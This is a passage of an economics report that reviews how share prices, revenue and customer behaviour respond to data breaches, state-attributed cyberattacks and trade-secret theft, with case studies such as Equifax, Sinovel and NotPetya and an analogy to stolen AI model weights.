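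In the US RepRisk sample, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found a loss of 0.39 percent over eleven days and 0.19 percent over 21 days. The 21-day estimate is too imprecise to determine whether the original loss of 0.30 percent disappeared, persisted or doubled, because it is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.8 percent to a gain of about 0.5 percent.

Akyildirim and colleagues make the best-known claim of a fast recovery, reporting that the fall of 0.25 percent reverses in about two weeks. This is less certain than it sounds because they estimated how much a company's daily return differed from normal during each window, rather than adding up the abnormal returns. Their figures therefore appear to be averages per day.

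The average daily loss shrinks as the window gets longer, even if the share price never recovers. Suppose a share loses 0.24 percent on each of two days and then has normal returns. Its total loss stays at 0.48 percent, but the average loss falls from 0.24 percent a day over two days to about 0.02 percent a day over 21 days. A researcher who looked only at the daily averages might think the effect had vanished.

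For severe breaches, Akyildirim and colleagues report −0.32 percent for the day of the news and the day after, −0.34 percent for the window ending on the fifth trading day, and −0.22 percent for the window ending on the tenth. If these are daily averages, the total loss grew from about 0.6 percent to 2.0 percent by the fifth day and 2.4 percent by the tenth, so it was still growing in the second week, though more slowly.

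Evidence over longer periods is mixed and generally weaker. Maréchal and colleagues report that a 2018 study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno found breached companies 3.5 percent behind after one year. Detecting a loss of that size would take about 180 breached companies, given the yearly noise of 24 percent in the previous section's example. *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026), by the commercial data provider ISS-Corporate, also reports a "significant and sustained" effect. It used share prices from 2022 to 2024 and covered incidents that affected at least 10,000 people, at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. But it compared the breached companies with the average company in the index, so some of the gap could reflect differences in industry or size.

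Several other studies found that share prices recover fully in the long run. The Council of Economic Advisers advised caution about these as well, because some had no proper control group and others might have picked up unrelated good news. It also said that breached companies might gain from the security improvements they make afterward. A later recovery may not show that the original loss was temporary, a problem covered in the section on how event studies can misstate a firm's loss.

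### Typical, average and worst cases

For a typical large company, the effect of a breach announcement on the share price is hard to distinguish from an ordinary week's movement. Kamiya and colleagues (2018) found a median loss of 0.50 percent over three days. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample, three-day returns averaged −0.30 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percent. If they followed a bell curve, about 47 percent of the companies would have done better than expected after the news.

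The average loss in dollars is much larger than the typical one. The Council of Economic Advisers put them at $498 million and $15 million. Losses in Maréchal and colleagues' sample totaled $277 billion, or about $1.7 billion per incident, with a median of $123 million. These figures are higher than the Council's partly because the sample includes some of the world's largest technology companies.

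Some published estimates of the average dollar loss are probably too high because the researchers multiplied the average percentage fall by the average market value. This is correct only if large and small companies lose the same percentage on average. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali multiplied 0.30 percent by $206 billion to get a loss of $619 million, but their own results suggest that the larger companies, which account for most of the market value, lost almost nothing. The true average may therefore be far below $619 million. Kamiya and colleagues calculated their figure of $439 million per attack the same way, and they too found that larger companies lost a smaller percentage.

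Share prices fall much further in the worst cases. Equifax's CAR after its 2017 breach was −41 percent, with a t statistic of −15.8, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. This is one of the few breaches for which an event study of a single company is convincing. At its lowest point, the share price was 34.9 percent below its level before the announcement. The CAR is larger because it adds up daily percentages without compounding them. Kamiya and colleagues note that the shares were still down by almost a quarter two months after the announcement.

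Ford and colleagues recorded an even larger fall, of 75 percent in three days, for the currency exchange company Travelex after an attack at the end of 2019. They excluded it from their averages as an outlier. The company later went into administration, a form of insolvency, and blamed both the attack and the pandemic.

A single disastrous breach can noticeably change the average loss. The Council's sample of 290 incidents ends in January 2017, eight months before Equifax announced its breach. Including Equifax would have raised the average loss from about 0.8 to 0.9 percent.

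Equifax was also unusually exposed because its business is collecting personal data, and the Council believed that the breach had put its entire business model at risk. Most companies that lose customers' data can keep selling the same products. An AI developer that lost its weights might be closer to Equifax's position if most of its revenue came from one model that rivals could then run.

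## Share prices after breaches attributed to governments

Nobody has shown that a company's share price falls by a different amount when the intruder worked for a state. The best-known estimate, an average loss of 1.11 percent across 14 incidents, is too imprecise to distinguish from the average for other breaches.

A company's share price could fall either less or more after a breach attributed to a government than after other breaches. A state can spend years and a great deal of money on a single target, so the victim can argue that no ordinary company would have stopped it. Investors who believe this have less reason to think the managers were careless. A state that collects personal data to spy on people also has little reason to sell it, which should mean less fraud for the company to pay for. But states often want things that matter more to a company than its customer records, such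 as designs, production costs and business plans, and some states attack to destroy data.

Blaming a government is also a weak excuse if the company's defenses were poor. *Cyber terrorism cases and stock market valuation effects* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes how intruders got into Equifax through a publicly known flaw that the company had not patched. The US government later identified them as Chinese military hackers. They reached other servers because Equifax had not separated its systems, and they copied data unnoticed for months because the company had forgotten to renew an encryption certificate. A much less capable attacker could probably have done the same.

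### The Council's state category

The 1.11 percent figure comes from the Council of Economic Advisers, which sorted its 290 incidents by searching their headlines for keywords. It removed, in order, data breaches, attacks that destroyed data or equipment, denial-of-service attacks, malicious software, and espionage and theft of intellectual property. It then searched the remaining headlines for "nation-states", Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, which put 14 incidents in the state category. The other 276 incidents had an average loss of about 0.78 percent.

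The Council put each incident in only one category, so it may have counted many state attacks under earlier categories. It would have counted a headline like "Chinese hackers steal customer data" as a data breach, and "North Korea blamed for ransomware" as malware. It acknowledged that states might have been involved in incidents in those earlier categories. The incidents it did count as state attacks were mostly ones whose headlines named a country but gave little detail about what the attackers had done.

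Some of the 14 may not have been state attacks. A search for "Russia" finds attacks by Russian criminals as well as by Russian spies, and the Council cautioned that a country's name in the news did not necessarily reflect the US government's view of who was responsible.

The sorting of cases into categories could have biased the state category's average loss in either direction. The Council found an average loss of 6.32 percent in its five cases of espionage or stolen intellectual property. If states carried out all five, adding them to the state category would raise its average loss to about 2.5 percent. If states instead carried out ten of the data breaches, and those ten were typical of their category, adding them would lower the state category's average loss to about 0.9 percent.

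Even if every incident were classified correctly, 14 would be too few to estimate the average effect of state attacks precisely. The Council published no t statistic for the category, but its overall results imply that CARs for individual incidents had a standard deviation of about 5.8 percent. If CARs after state attacks varied as much as the rest, the data are compatible with an average anywhere from a loss of 4.1 percent to a gain of 1.9 percent.

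The 14 incidents are also probably unrepresentative of states' cyberattacks. They make up about 5 percent of the Council's sample, whereas the telecommunications company Verizon, in a 2017 report that the Council cites, attributed 18 percent of breaches to state-affiliated groups. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Verizon's data cover many organizations that are not listed companies. Still, companies often miss intrusions by states, so the attacks that reach the news are more likely to be ones that shut down computers or websites, or that the attackers publicized. A state that copied an AI developer's weights would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

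### Fourteen politically motivated attacks

Few other researchers separate state attackers from the rest. Most studies of breached companies sort incidents by what the attackers took or how they got in. Smith and colleagues come closer by studying 14 attacks between 2010 and 2019 that they classify as cyberterrorism, meaning attacks intended to intimidate or coerce for a political or social purpose. They link six of these attacks to China or Russia.

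Smith and colleagues compared each company's share price with the Dow Jones index. One day after the news, the companies' shares had fallen by an average of 1.55 percent and the index by 0.07 percent. After seven days the falls were 5.08 and 0.76 percent. These differences, which the researchers call significant, are significant only at the 10 percent level.

The results also depend heavily on Equifax. Without it, the average fall in share prices shrinks from 1.55 to 0.62 percent after one day, and from 5.08 to 2.9 percent after seven days. Excluding Equifax changes the average even more among the six attacks linked to states. The table shows how share prices changed after those six attacks, without adjusting for the market.

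| Company | Date of the news | After one day | After seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January 2010 | −0.57% | about −6.8% |
| Merck | June 2017 | −0.58% | −3.63% |
| FedEx | June 2017 | +1.32% | +1.95% |
| Equifax | September 2017 | −13.66% | −33.87% |
| Amazon | October 2018 | −1.04% | −7.78% |
| Apple | October 2018 | −1.62% | −4.66% |
| Average of all six | | −2.69% | about −9.1% |
| Average without Equifax | | **−0.50%** | **about −4.2%** |

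The larger seven-day falls have other plausible explanations. When Google disclosed its breach, it also said that it might leave China, which would have meant losing business there. The US market fell by about 5 percent in the seven trading days after the Amazon and Apple story, and Apple's shares did slightly better than the market.

It is also doubtful that the attack on Amazon and Apple happened. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips in servers used by both companies, which flatly denied it. Their share prices may still show how investors reacted to the accusation, but not what a real breach would have cost.

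Merck and FedEx are better examples because the damage was real and large. Both were victims of NotPetya, malicious software that Russia's military intelligence agency released against Ukraine and that spread worldwide. Merck, a drug company, lost the use of 30,000 computers and 7,500 servers for more than two weeks and put its damages at $870 million. FedEx reported recovery costs of $400 million and had no insurance for such an attack, yet its shares rose in the week after the attack. Investors could not have known the full cost in the first few days, so the initial share-price reaction is a poor measure of either company's losses.

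The method may also miss part of the reaction. Smith and colleagues measured every change from the share price on the day of the news, which leaves out any movement earlier that day. For example, attackers began flooding JPMorgan Chase's website with traffic one morning in September 2012, and the study's figures exclude the 0.19 percent rise in the bank's shares that day.

The average fall one day after the other eight attacks was only 0.70 percent, but these attacks are not a reliable comparison group for attackers who were not states, because a state may have been behind six of them. Those six were traffic floods against American financial companies, claimed by a group that said it was protesting against an offensive video. Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security company CrowdStrike, thought at the time that this explanation was a ruse. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians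 with attacks on American banks in the same period and said they had worked on behalf of Iran's government.

If Iran was responsible for all six floods, only two of the 14 attacks are left for the comparison. One was a flood against Amazon's cloud service in 2019 by an unidentified attacker, and the other was a $900,000 theft from a customer of Bank of the West. Five of the six floods also happened within about three weeks, so one piece of news about banks could have moved several of the share prices. The study therefore cannot show whether investors treat state attackers differently.

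### When the attacker is named later

A company often discloses a breach long before anyone publicly identifies the intruder. Its share price can then react twice, once to the breach and once to the attribution.

Suppose a breach will cost a company $500 million if criminals were responsible but only $200 million if a state was, and investors think there is a 40 percent chance that it was a state. When the company discloses the breach, its market value falls by $380 million, the average of the two possible losses weighted by their probabilities. If the government later blames a state, the value rises by $180 million.

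A researcher who measured only the reaction to the disclosure would find a loss of $380 million, and one who measured only the reaction to the attribution would find a gain of $180 million. The true cost is the sum of the two changes, a loss of $200 million. If theft by a state were instead the more expensive kind, with the two costs reversed, the company's value would fall by $320 million at the disclosure and by another $180 million at the attribution.

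Equifax is the clearest case of a long delay between the disclosure of a breach and its attribution to a government. When the company's shares fell sharply in September 2017, the public did not know who the intruders were. Smith and colleagues recount that investigators spent months watching criminal marketplaces for the stolen data, and began to suspect Chinese state hackers when none of it appeared for sale.

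The US government charged four members of the Chinese military with the Equifax breach on February 10, 2020, almost two and a half years after the company disclosed it. Equifax's cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −41 percent therefore measures how investors reacted to a catastrophic breach by unknown intruders, not the penalty for losing data to a state, although the breach now appears on lists of state attacks. Investors in 2017 may well have assumed that criminals would use the data for fraud.

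The 2020 announcement about the Equifax breach would be hard to interpret even with a precise measure of the share-price reaction. Investors had already had more than two years to learn about the costs of the breach, and the announcement contained several pieces of news. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Accused of Equifax Hack* (2020), the hackers took Equifax's intellectual property as well as the personal information of nearly half of all Americans, which is bad news for shareholders. The department also said that Equifax's cooperation had been critical to the case, which might help the company's reputation.

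Investors can anticipate an attribution, and after the attack on Sony Pictures they had good reason to suspect North Korea well before the FBI blamed it. The studio's employees and the public learned of the attack on November 24, 2014. On December 8, the hackers demanded that the studio stop showing a "movie of terrorism", which most people took to mean *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. The FBI named North Korea on December 19. If investors in the example above were already 90 percent sure before the attribution, it would add only $30 million to the company's value, compared with $180 million if they had thought the chance was 40 percent.

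Sometimes a breach and its attribution become public together. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese nationals with hacking several American organizations, including a subsidiary of the German solar company SolarWorld. The Council of Economic Advisers found that SolarWorld then lost 35 percent of its market value, or €178 million. The theft took place in 2012 but became widely known only through the charges, so investors' reaction to the theft cannot be separated from their reaction to the attribution. Because SolarWorld's shares were so volatile, the loss fell just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level (t = −1.9).

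Companies also have some choice about whether to blame a state. Claiming that the attacker was unusually capable can help shift blame, but Brett Callow, who advises victims of cyberattacks at FTI Consulting, told the trade publication Channel Dive that attribution was "extremely risky". A government might retaliate diplomatically, and a criminal gang might leak the data. If breaches that companies blame on states have small share-price effects, this may be partly because companies are more likely to blame a state when they expect it to help them.

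### What the victim sells

The victim's business may affect the share price more than the attacker's identity does. Equifax's business depended on the personal data that intruders took, whereas Sony Pictures made films and television programs and belonged to a much larger company with many other businesses.

The hackers who attacked Sony claimed to have taken more than 100 terabytes of data, including unreleased films, private emails and employees' health records. Executives shut down the computer systems and communicated in person or by telephone. The studio canceled the film's planned theatrical release after the hackers threatened moviegoers, then offered it online and in 300 small theaters. Even so, the Council found that share prices rose during the attack.

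One reason is that investors could not buy shares in the studio alone, only in its parent, the Sony Corporation, which got about 11 percent of its revenue from the studio. If the studio also made up 11 percent of the parent's value, an attack that destroyed a tenth of the studio's value would lower the parent's share price by about 1.1 percent, which good news from another division could easily offset. The known costs were also small. Press reports in early 2015 put the damage at $41 million, about half a percent of the studio's annual sales, although this did not include all the costs of lawsuits and lost film profits.

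The share prices of companies that sell security or run other companies' systems could be more vulnerable to breaches, because customers rely on these companies to keep intruders out. In 2020, suspected Russian state hackers inserted malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' Orion software, which thousands of customers installed. SolarWinds faced heavy criticism for lax security. Because its software had let the attackers into customers' networks, customers had a strong reason to reconsider using it.

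Customers would have had the same reason to distrust SolarWinds's software if criminals had breached it, so a large fall in such a company's shares would mainly reflect the failure of its product. An AI developer whose weights were stolen would not necessarily be in the same position, because copying the weights does not by itself give the thief access to customers' data or systems.

Amazon's case in 2019 also suggests that infrastructure suppliers do not always suffer a large penalty. The traffic flood disrupted its cloud service for about eight hours and affected many of the companies that used it, but Amazon's shares were only 0.68 percent lower seven days later. This is weak evidence, because an interruption is less serious than an intrusion and Amazon also has a huge retail business.

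Attacks by states can benefit security suppliers, because governments and companies buy more protection in response. Between 2000 and 2020, the shares of 16 listed companies that sell security to the US government, including Microsoft and Lockheed Martin, moved together more closely in years when state attacks on American targets were more severe. Security companies that sell mainly to private customers showed no clear pattern of this kind.

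Shares can move together whether they rise or fall, so this finding does not show whether the attacks helped or hurt the suppliers. The attacks also became more severe over the two decades, while the shares increasingly moved together. These trends could have had unrelated causes, and 21 years of data are not enough to rule that out.

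## What stolen trade secrets cost the firm that owned them

A company whose trade secrets are stolen may have to compete against its own technology, unlike one that loses customers' records. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, such as source code, a chemical process or a list of planned prices. Unpublished model weights broadly fit that definition, so trade secret theft is a closer guide to weight theft than breaches of customer data are.

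A firm whose trade secret is stolen still has its own copy but loses exclusive use of it. The Council of Economic Advisers described how this lowers the firm's value. A competitor can use findings it did not pay for, which reduces the victim's future revenue. Legal action is expensive and often fails, especially against a foreign thief. Investors may also demand a higher return, because the theft shows that the firm's technology is both sought after and poorly protected.

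A firm does not always lose all of its exclusivity when a trade secret is stolen. *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021) points out that the thief may keep the secret from everyone else for its own commercial use. A secret shared by two companies can still be worth a lot to both.

### Share prices when a theft becomes public

The earliest estimate comes from Carr and Gorman, who studied 11 US criminal cases in 2001. The victims' shares had an average abnormal return of −0.89 percent on the day of the news, significant at the 5 percent level.

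The Council's average loss of 6.32 percent is much larger, but it comes from only five cases. If returns in those cases varied as much as in the rest of its sample, the true average could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 percent. A single large loss could also produce that average, for example if one company lost 30 percent and the other four lost 0.4 percent each.

Searle and Vivian used a much larger sample and found almost no average share-price reaction. They searched the records of all 94 US federal district courts for criminal cases under the Economic Espionage Act, which made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in 1996. They found 214 cases up to 2020, which yielded 103 events at companies that were publicly traded at the time. They dated each event to its first public mention in the press, a court filing or a Justice Department announcement.

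The average abnormal return was slightly positive over the three days around the news, between −0.05 and −0.15 percent over 11 days, and between −0.37 and −0.49 percent over 21 days, depending on the benchmark. *Do trade secrets matter* (2021), a plain-language summary of the research, reports that there was still no significant reaction after adjusting for the victim's industry, the type and claimed value of the secret, and the sophistication of the crime.

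The average firm may still have lost value. The differences that Searle and Vivian report between groups of cases imply that eleven-day returns had a standard deviation of nearly 7 percent. By a rough calculation, the average is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.3 percent to an equal gain. The study could easily have missed an average loss of 0.8 percent, the size found in several samples of other breaches, but it could not have missed a loss of 6 percent.

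Apple's two cases show how noisy the individual returns are. Both involved secrets from its self-driving car research, and the alleged beneficiaries were Chinese. Apple's abnormal return over five days was 0.15 percent after the first case, in July 2018, and 8.22 percent after the second, in January 2019. The theft presumably did not cause the second return, since Apple's shares were recovering from a sharp fall earlier that month, when it lowered its revenue forecast.

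Many of the stolen secrets were also worth little compared with the companies that owned them. Searle and Vivian took values from court documents and sentences for 87 of the thefts. The average was about $95 million, but the geometric mean, which a few huge values affect much less, was $2.7 million. General Electric and DuPont were the victims in five cases each, and Microsoft in four. $2.7 million is less than 0.03 percent of the value of a $10 billion company, far too little for an event study to detect.

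### Which thefts lower share prices

Share prices fell after some kinds of theft. The table compares eleven-day abnormal returns for cases with and without each characteristic. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the characteristic had no effect.

| Characteristic | Cases with it | Average return with it | Average return without it | Probability by chance |
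|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company is among the defendants | 7 | −6.26% | +0.44% | 7% |
| The victim also brought a civil suit | 11 | −3.09% | +0.34% | 19% |
| The secret was worth $12 million or more | 28 | −2.35% | +0.77% | 4% |
| The thief was an outsider | 22 | −2.30% | +0.61% | 9% |
| The victim spent at least 10% of sales on research | 37 | −1.20% | +0.66% | 15% |
| A foreign party stood to benefit | 53 | −0.30% | +0.24% | 68% |

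The large loss when a company is among the defendants makes economic sense, because a competitor can use the secret at once, while an employee who copies files may never find a buyer. The result for research-intensive companies is weaker. With a different benchmark, their loss was 1.58 percent, and the difference from other companies became significant at the 10 percent level. Searle and Vivian tested 15 characteristics, so one or two would probably have reached that level by chance.

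They also gave each theft one point for each of four features: a corporate defendant, a civil suit, a high-value secret and an outside thief. Thefts with no points had an average return of +1.59 percent. The average fell with each additional point, to −0.59, −3.04, −6.41 and −9.64 percent. This trend was significant at the 5 percent level.

The index leaves out other plausible signs of severity, such as advanced computer skills and deliberate targeting of a specific secret, neither of which had shown an effect. If Searle and Vivian chose the index's four features after seeing the results, the trend looks stronger than it is.

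Share prices also respond to court decisions. Li, Liu and Wang (2020), in *Economic Outcomes of Corporate Espionage*, studied 137 trade secret lawsuits and found positive abnormal returns around favorable decisions and negative ones around unfavorable decisions. The damage to companies that lost their cases was long-lasting. Investors who hear of a prosecution therefore learn that the company has lost a secret, but also that a court might stop the thief from using it, which could offset part of the fall in the share price.

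### Revenue and research spending after espionage

Losses look much larger in company accounts. In their March 2026 working paper *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli found that revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 percent within five years at companies that lost secrets to espionage.

Researchers collected 164 cases of foreign economic espionage against US companies. They searched court records and about 3,000 pages on Justice Department websites, then added cases from think tanks, journalists, legal scholars, news articles and cybersecurity companies. They excluded thefts of customer data alone, which they did not consider central to a company's advantage over its competitors. China was the suspected beneficiary in 129 cases.

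The thief delivered the information to the intended recipient in 126 cases and failed in the other 38. In one of the failed attempts, David Lee, a technical director at the paint company Valspar, downloaded its secrets to a thumb drive before taking a job with a competitor in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could hand them over.

Kao and Tadepalli identified a victim in 130 cases. These cases involved 142 companies, 108 of which were publicly listed at some point or belonged to a listed company. In over half of the cases, the victim was one of the three largest listed companies in its narrowly defined industry.

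The researchers compared each victim with companies in the same industry that were not known targets. In simplified form, their model is

y = f + c + g + e

Here y is the logarithm of a company's revenue in a given year. f is a constant for that company, which removes lasting differences in size, and c is a constant for its industry in that year, which removes booms and slumps that affect the whole industry. g is the effect of espionage a given number of years after it began, and e is everything else. The researchers estimated g separately for each year from four years before the theft to ten years after it, and found no sign that the victims had been falling behind beforehand.

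A fall of 40 percent in this model means that the victim's revenue is 40 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept up with similar companies. For example, if a victim's revenue drops from $100 million to $90 million over five years while that of similar companies rises from $100 million to $150 million, the fall is 40 percent, even though the victim's own revenue shrank by only 10 percent. The estimate therefore covers companies that failed to grow as well as companies that shrank.

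The effect was also smaller in the early years. Over all the years after a successful theft began, the companies' revenue was on average about 24 percent lower, and their intangible assets were about 31 percent lower. Research spending fell later than revenue, and its average drop of about 16 percent was not statistically significant.

### The test with failed attempts

Kao and Tadepalli ran the same analysis on companies where the attempted theft failed, because companies that attract spies may differ from their competitors in ways that would have reduced their sales anyway. If such differences explained the victims' decline, the companies that kept their secrets should have declined too. There was no significant effect on their revenue or research spending.

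Failed theft attempts are a good test in principle, but there are few of them. Revenue at the companies involved was about 5 percent lower afterward, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 24 percent to a rise of about 20 percent. A 24 percent fall is as large as the average fall after successful thefts.

Kao and Tadepalli report that a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance only 0.3 percent of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty they report for each estimate, which would imply a probability of about 11 percent if the estimates were independent. The 0.3 percent figure is possible only if the errors in the two estimates are strongly correlated. For research spending, even they found no statistically significant difference between successful and failed thefts.

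The two groups of companies may also differ in other ways. A badly run company could be more likely both to let a thief escape and to lose sales. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge this possibility and found no significant differences between the groups before the espionage, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out large ones. Typical revenue was about 80 percent higher among the successfully targeted companies, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

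### Where the losses were largest

The fall in revenue came entirely from cases where the victim claimed above-median damages. It was largest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli's preferred explanation is that a stolen technology soon becomes obsolete in a fast-moving industry, whereas a company in a slower one may depend on the same few technologies for decades. They note that such companies may also be less able to invent a replacement.

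This seems to conflict with Searle and Vivian's finding that share prices fell more at research-intensive companies. However, one result concerns the industry's research spending and the other the company's own, and both are fairly weak. The disagreement matters for AI developers because they spend heavily on research in a field where models become outdated quickly.

Kao and Tadepalli also looked beyond the victims and found that US exports in targeted industries fell by about 40 percent over ten years, while global exports in those industries fell by 10 percent. A draft dated eleven weeks earlier (Kao and Tadepalli 2025) put the fall in US exports at 60 percent. The main estimates for individual companies did not change between the two versions.

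The export result is also hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The researchers found no meaningful effect on other companies in the victim's industry, so the victims' own losses would have to account for nearly all of the fall in exports. They suggest this is possible because a few large companies dominate many industries and thieves target some industries repeatedly. Chinese exports in the targeted industries also did not rise relative to those in other industries, although stolen technology may have helped Chinese companies sell more at home. The export figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating E, the external cost of a theft.

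Two other research teams have used espionage cases to study the value of secrets. Michaelides and colleagues (2024) estimated that value from changes in companies' market value across 72 incidents. Curti and colleagues (2024) studied how companies' innovation responded to 52 thefts. Kao and Tadepalli say their own sources include all the data that Michaelides and colleagues used, so agreement between those two studies would be weaker evidence than agreement between studies with independent samples.

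### How victims respond

Kao and Tadepalli found little sign that companies guarded their knowledge more closely after losing 40 percent of their revenue to espionage. The victims' patent filings per dollar of research spending did not fall, as they would have if the companies had begun to keep more inventions secret. The companies worked with inventors in China as often as before and stayed in the Chinese market. They also hired recent Chinese graduates of US science and engineering programs at the same rate relative to their revenue.

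The number of Asian scientists at the victim firms fell by about 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for other scientists. The difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Employees' reviews of the companies did not become more negative about inclusion, so Kao and Tadepalli think the Asian scientists probably had better job offers elsewhere.

Executives hardly discussed the thefts in public. The researchers used a language model to compare more than 16,000 features of what executives and analysts said on earnings calls before and after successful and failed theft attempts. Only two features differed significantly, and both were stylistic, such as the use of the word "while".

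Managers may have stayed silent to reassure shareholders or protect their own careers, or they may have been too confident of their lead over competitors. They may also have known about the risk and already taken what they considered the right precautions.

None of these measures covers security itself. A victim could have restricted employees' access to files or hired more security staff without changing its patents or its hiring of Chinese graduates. Kao and Tadepalli doubt that companies responded only in ways the data do not capture, but their results cannot show whether victims spent more on protection. If victims did not, the argument that weak incentives come from small losses would need revising, because the firm's private loss, L, would be large and managers would have failed to act on it.

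### Why the estimates disagree

Timing could explain much of the gap between a share-price reaction near zero and a 40 percent fall in revenue. In Kao and Tadepalli's data, the median time between the start of the espionage and its public announcement was 2.2 years, and the average was more than three years. By then the victim may already have lost sales, and investors may have lowered the share price without knowing the cause.

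Suppose a theft eventually reduces a $10 billion company's value by $2 billion. Investors see sales slipping and mark the company down by $1.9 billion over two years. When prosecutors announce the case, the value falls by the remaining $100 million. An event study of the announcement would find a loss of about 1 percent, although the true loss was 20 percent.

Kao and Tadepalli's analysis of share prices partly supports this explanation. The victim firms' market value was 20 to 30 percent lower than expected two years after the espionage began, usually before the public knew about it. It fell only about 4 percent in the week after the announcement, and that estimate is imprecise.

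However, they also found a further fall of about 20 percent in the two years after the announcement, which the delay cannot explain. If investors had understood the damage when they heard about the theft, the price would have fallen immediately. Such a slow fall would mean investors had badly underestimated the damage, and anyone could have profited by short-selling the victims' shares.

Investors may well have made that mistake. Secrets are hard to value, and analysts heard little about the thefts on earnings calls. But a faulty benchmark could produce the same result. Kao and Tadepalli appear to have estimated each company's normal return from only 30 days of returns before the theft. An error of 0.05 percentage points a day in that estimate would add up to 25 percentage points over 500 trading days.

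The samples also differ. Kao and Tadepalli's main results cover only successful thefts for foreign beneficiaries, while Searle and Vivian included thefts for domestic competitors and did not separate successful attempts from failed ones. Including failed attempts would shrink the average loss, but not enough to hide a very large one. If a quarter of the attempts failed and caused no loss, a 4 percent loss from the successful ones would still produce an overall average of 3 percent.

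Both samples depend heavily on prosecuted thefts, which may be the worst ones. A company has to notice a theft and then decide to report it, and one that has lost little has less reason to risk a trial that could embarrass it or reveal more of the secret. This selection cannot explain why the two studies disagree, but it is a good reason not to apply the 40 percent figure to an ordinary theft. Undetected thefts at the comparison companies, if there were any, would have the opposite effect and make the victims' relative losses look too small.

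Other shocks may have hit the victims at the same time as the thefts. A foreign competitor expanding into a market has the most reason to steal from the market leader, and would take some of the leader's sales even without the stolen secret. Comparing the victims with other companies in the industry removes only the shocks that affect them all equally. The failed attempts address this problem directly, since thieves presumably chose those targets for similar reasons, but there are too few to be conclusive.

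Searle and Vivian acknowledge that their method, which measures the reaction to an announcement, may miss longer-term damage. Their conclusion that managers should not prioritize protecting trade secrets if their main goal is to protect shareholders is therefore too strong. Kao and Tadepalli's estimate of the fall in revenue may be far too high and still justify much more protection. Even if the true fall were only 10 percent, a quarter of what they found, a lasting loss of that size would lower a company's value by far more than a typical data breach does.

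### American Superconductor and Sinovel

American Superconductor (AMSC) sold wind turbine technology to the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, which accounted for about three quarters of AMSC's revenue. In March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC $100 million and had agreed to buy another $700 million of goods and services, but in April it stopped accepting AMSC's shipments. Sinovel paid an AMSC employee for source code that it then used in its own turbines. One conspirator wrote to another, "if you succeed, Sinovel can separate from AMSC."

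Searle and Vivian date the news of the theft to September 14, 2011. They found a cumulative abnormal return of −22.37 percent over five days and −15.35 percent over eleven. Even the larger figure probably understates what AMSC's shareholders lost, because it leaves out any losses in the months between Sinovel's refusal to accept more shipments and the September news. Ten years later, AMSC's shares had still not regained their level from before April 2011.

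In 2018 the US Justice Department said that AMSC had lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs because of Sinovel's scheme. That figure may be too high as a measure of the theft alone. Sinovel also owed AMSC $100 million and canceled $700 million in orders, which could have ruined AMSC even without the theft. But Sinovel might not have been able to abandon the contracts without the stolen code. Kao and Tadepalli's study counts every loss from the year the espionage began, so it would also attribute the canceled orders to the theft.

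AMSC's case alone lowers Searle and Vivian's eleven-day average by about 0.15 percentage points, which is as large as the entire average loss with one of their benchmarks. It is also one of the seven cases with a corporate defendant. Without it, the average loss in those cases would be about 5 or 6 percent, still well above the average for customer-data breaches.

AMSC was unusually vulnerable because the thief was also its main customer. If another turbine maker had taken the same code, AMSC would have faced a new competitor but might have kept most of its orders, at least for a while.

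## Whether customers leave after a breach

Most customers stay after a breach. Researchers who track what customers do, rather than what they say they will do, usually find a small fall in spending or use that fades within weeks or months. A few studies find larger and longer losses, mainly at retailers and at hospitals with several breaches, but that evidence is weaker.

When customers leave after a breach, the company bears part of the harm that the breach did to them. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) describes the fear of losing customers as the main way that breach disclosure laws should improve security. If customers don't leave, those laws give companies much less incentive to improve it.

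When customers leave a breached company, its competitors gain most of what it loses. The prospect of losing customers can therefore give a company a strong reason to prevent breaches, even though society as a whole loses much less from their departure than the company does.

### What customers say and what they do

Surveys of people's intentions suggest that companies would lose many customers after a breach. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 US consumers by Cyberint, a company that sells information about cyber threats, more than 60 percent said they were likely to stop shopping with a retailer after a breach. The share was 74 percent among those with higher incomes, according to Chain Store Age's *Here's how consumers respond to a retailer data breach*.

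Few people report leaving a company after a breach. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (2016) describes a survey of US adults, 26 percent of whom remembered being notified of a breach in the previous year. Only 11 percent of respondents had stopped dealing with the breached company, while 62 percent had accepted its offer of free credit monitoring.

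Surveys of patients show the same gap between saying they would leave and leaving. *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2015) cites a 2012 survey in which 57 percent said they would want to find another provider if theirs lost their records. In later surveys by the same firm, 71 percent said they rarely left a provider after a breach. Many thought that breaches affected most providers anyway (61 percent) or that finding a comparable one was too difficult (67 percent).

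Even answers about past behavior depend on memory, and people may say they left a store when they only shop there less often. Records of purchases and visits are more reliable.

### Purchases, payments and visits

*The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) studies a retailer that sold through several channels and had a breach that exposed customers in only one of them. The researchers could therefore compare the spending of customers whose data were stolen with that of customers whose data were safe, before and after the announcement. This difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the second group's spending from the change in the first's, which removes seasonal swings that affect both.

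Customers whose data the intruders took spent significantly less, but they also moved to the retailer's other channels, so the retailer kept some of their business. The most loyal customers cut their spending least. Hydari and colleagues note that the effect weakened over time. The comparison would miss any fall in spending among customers who heard about the breach but whose data were not taken.

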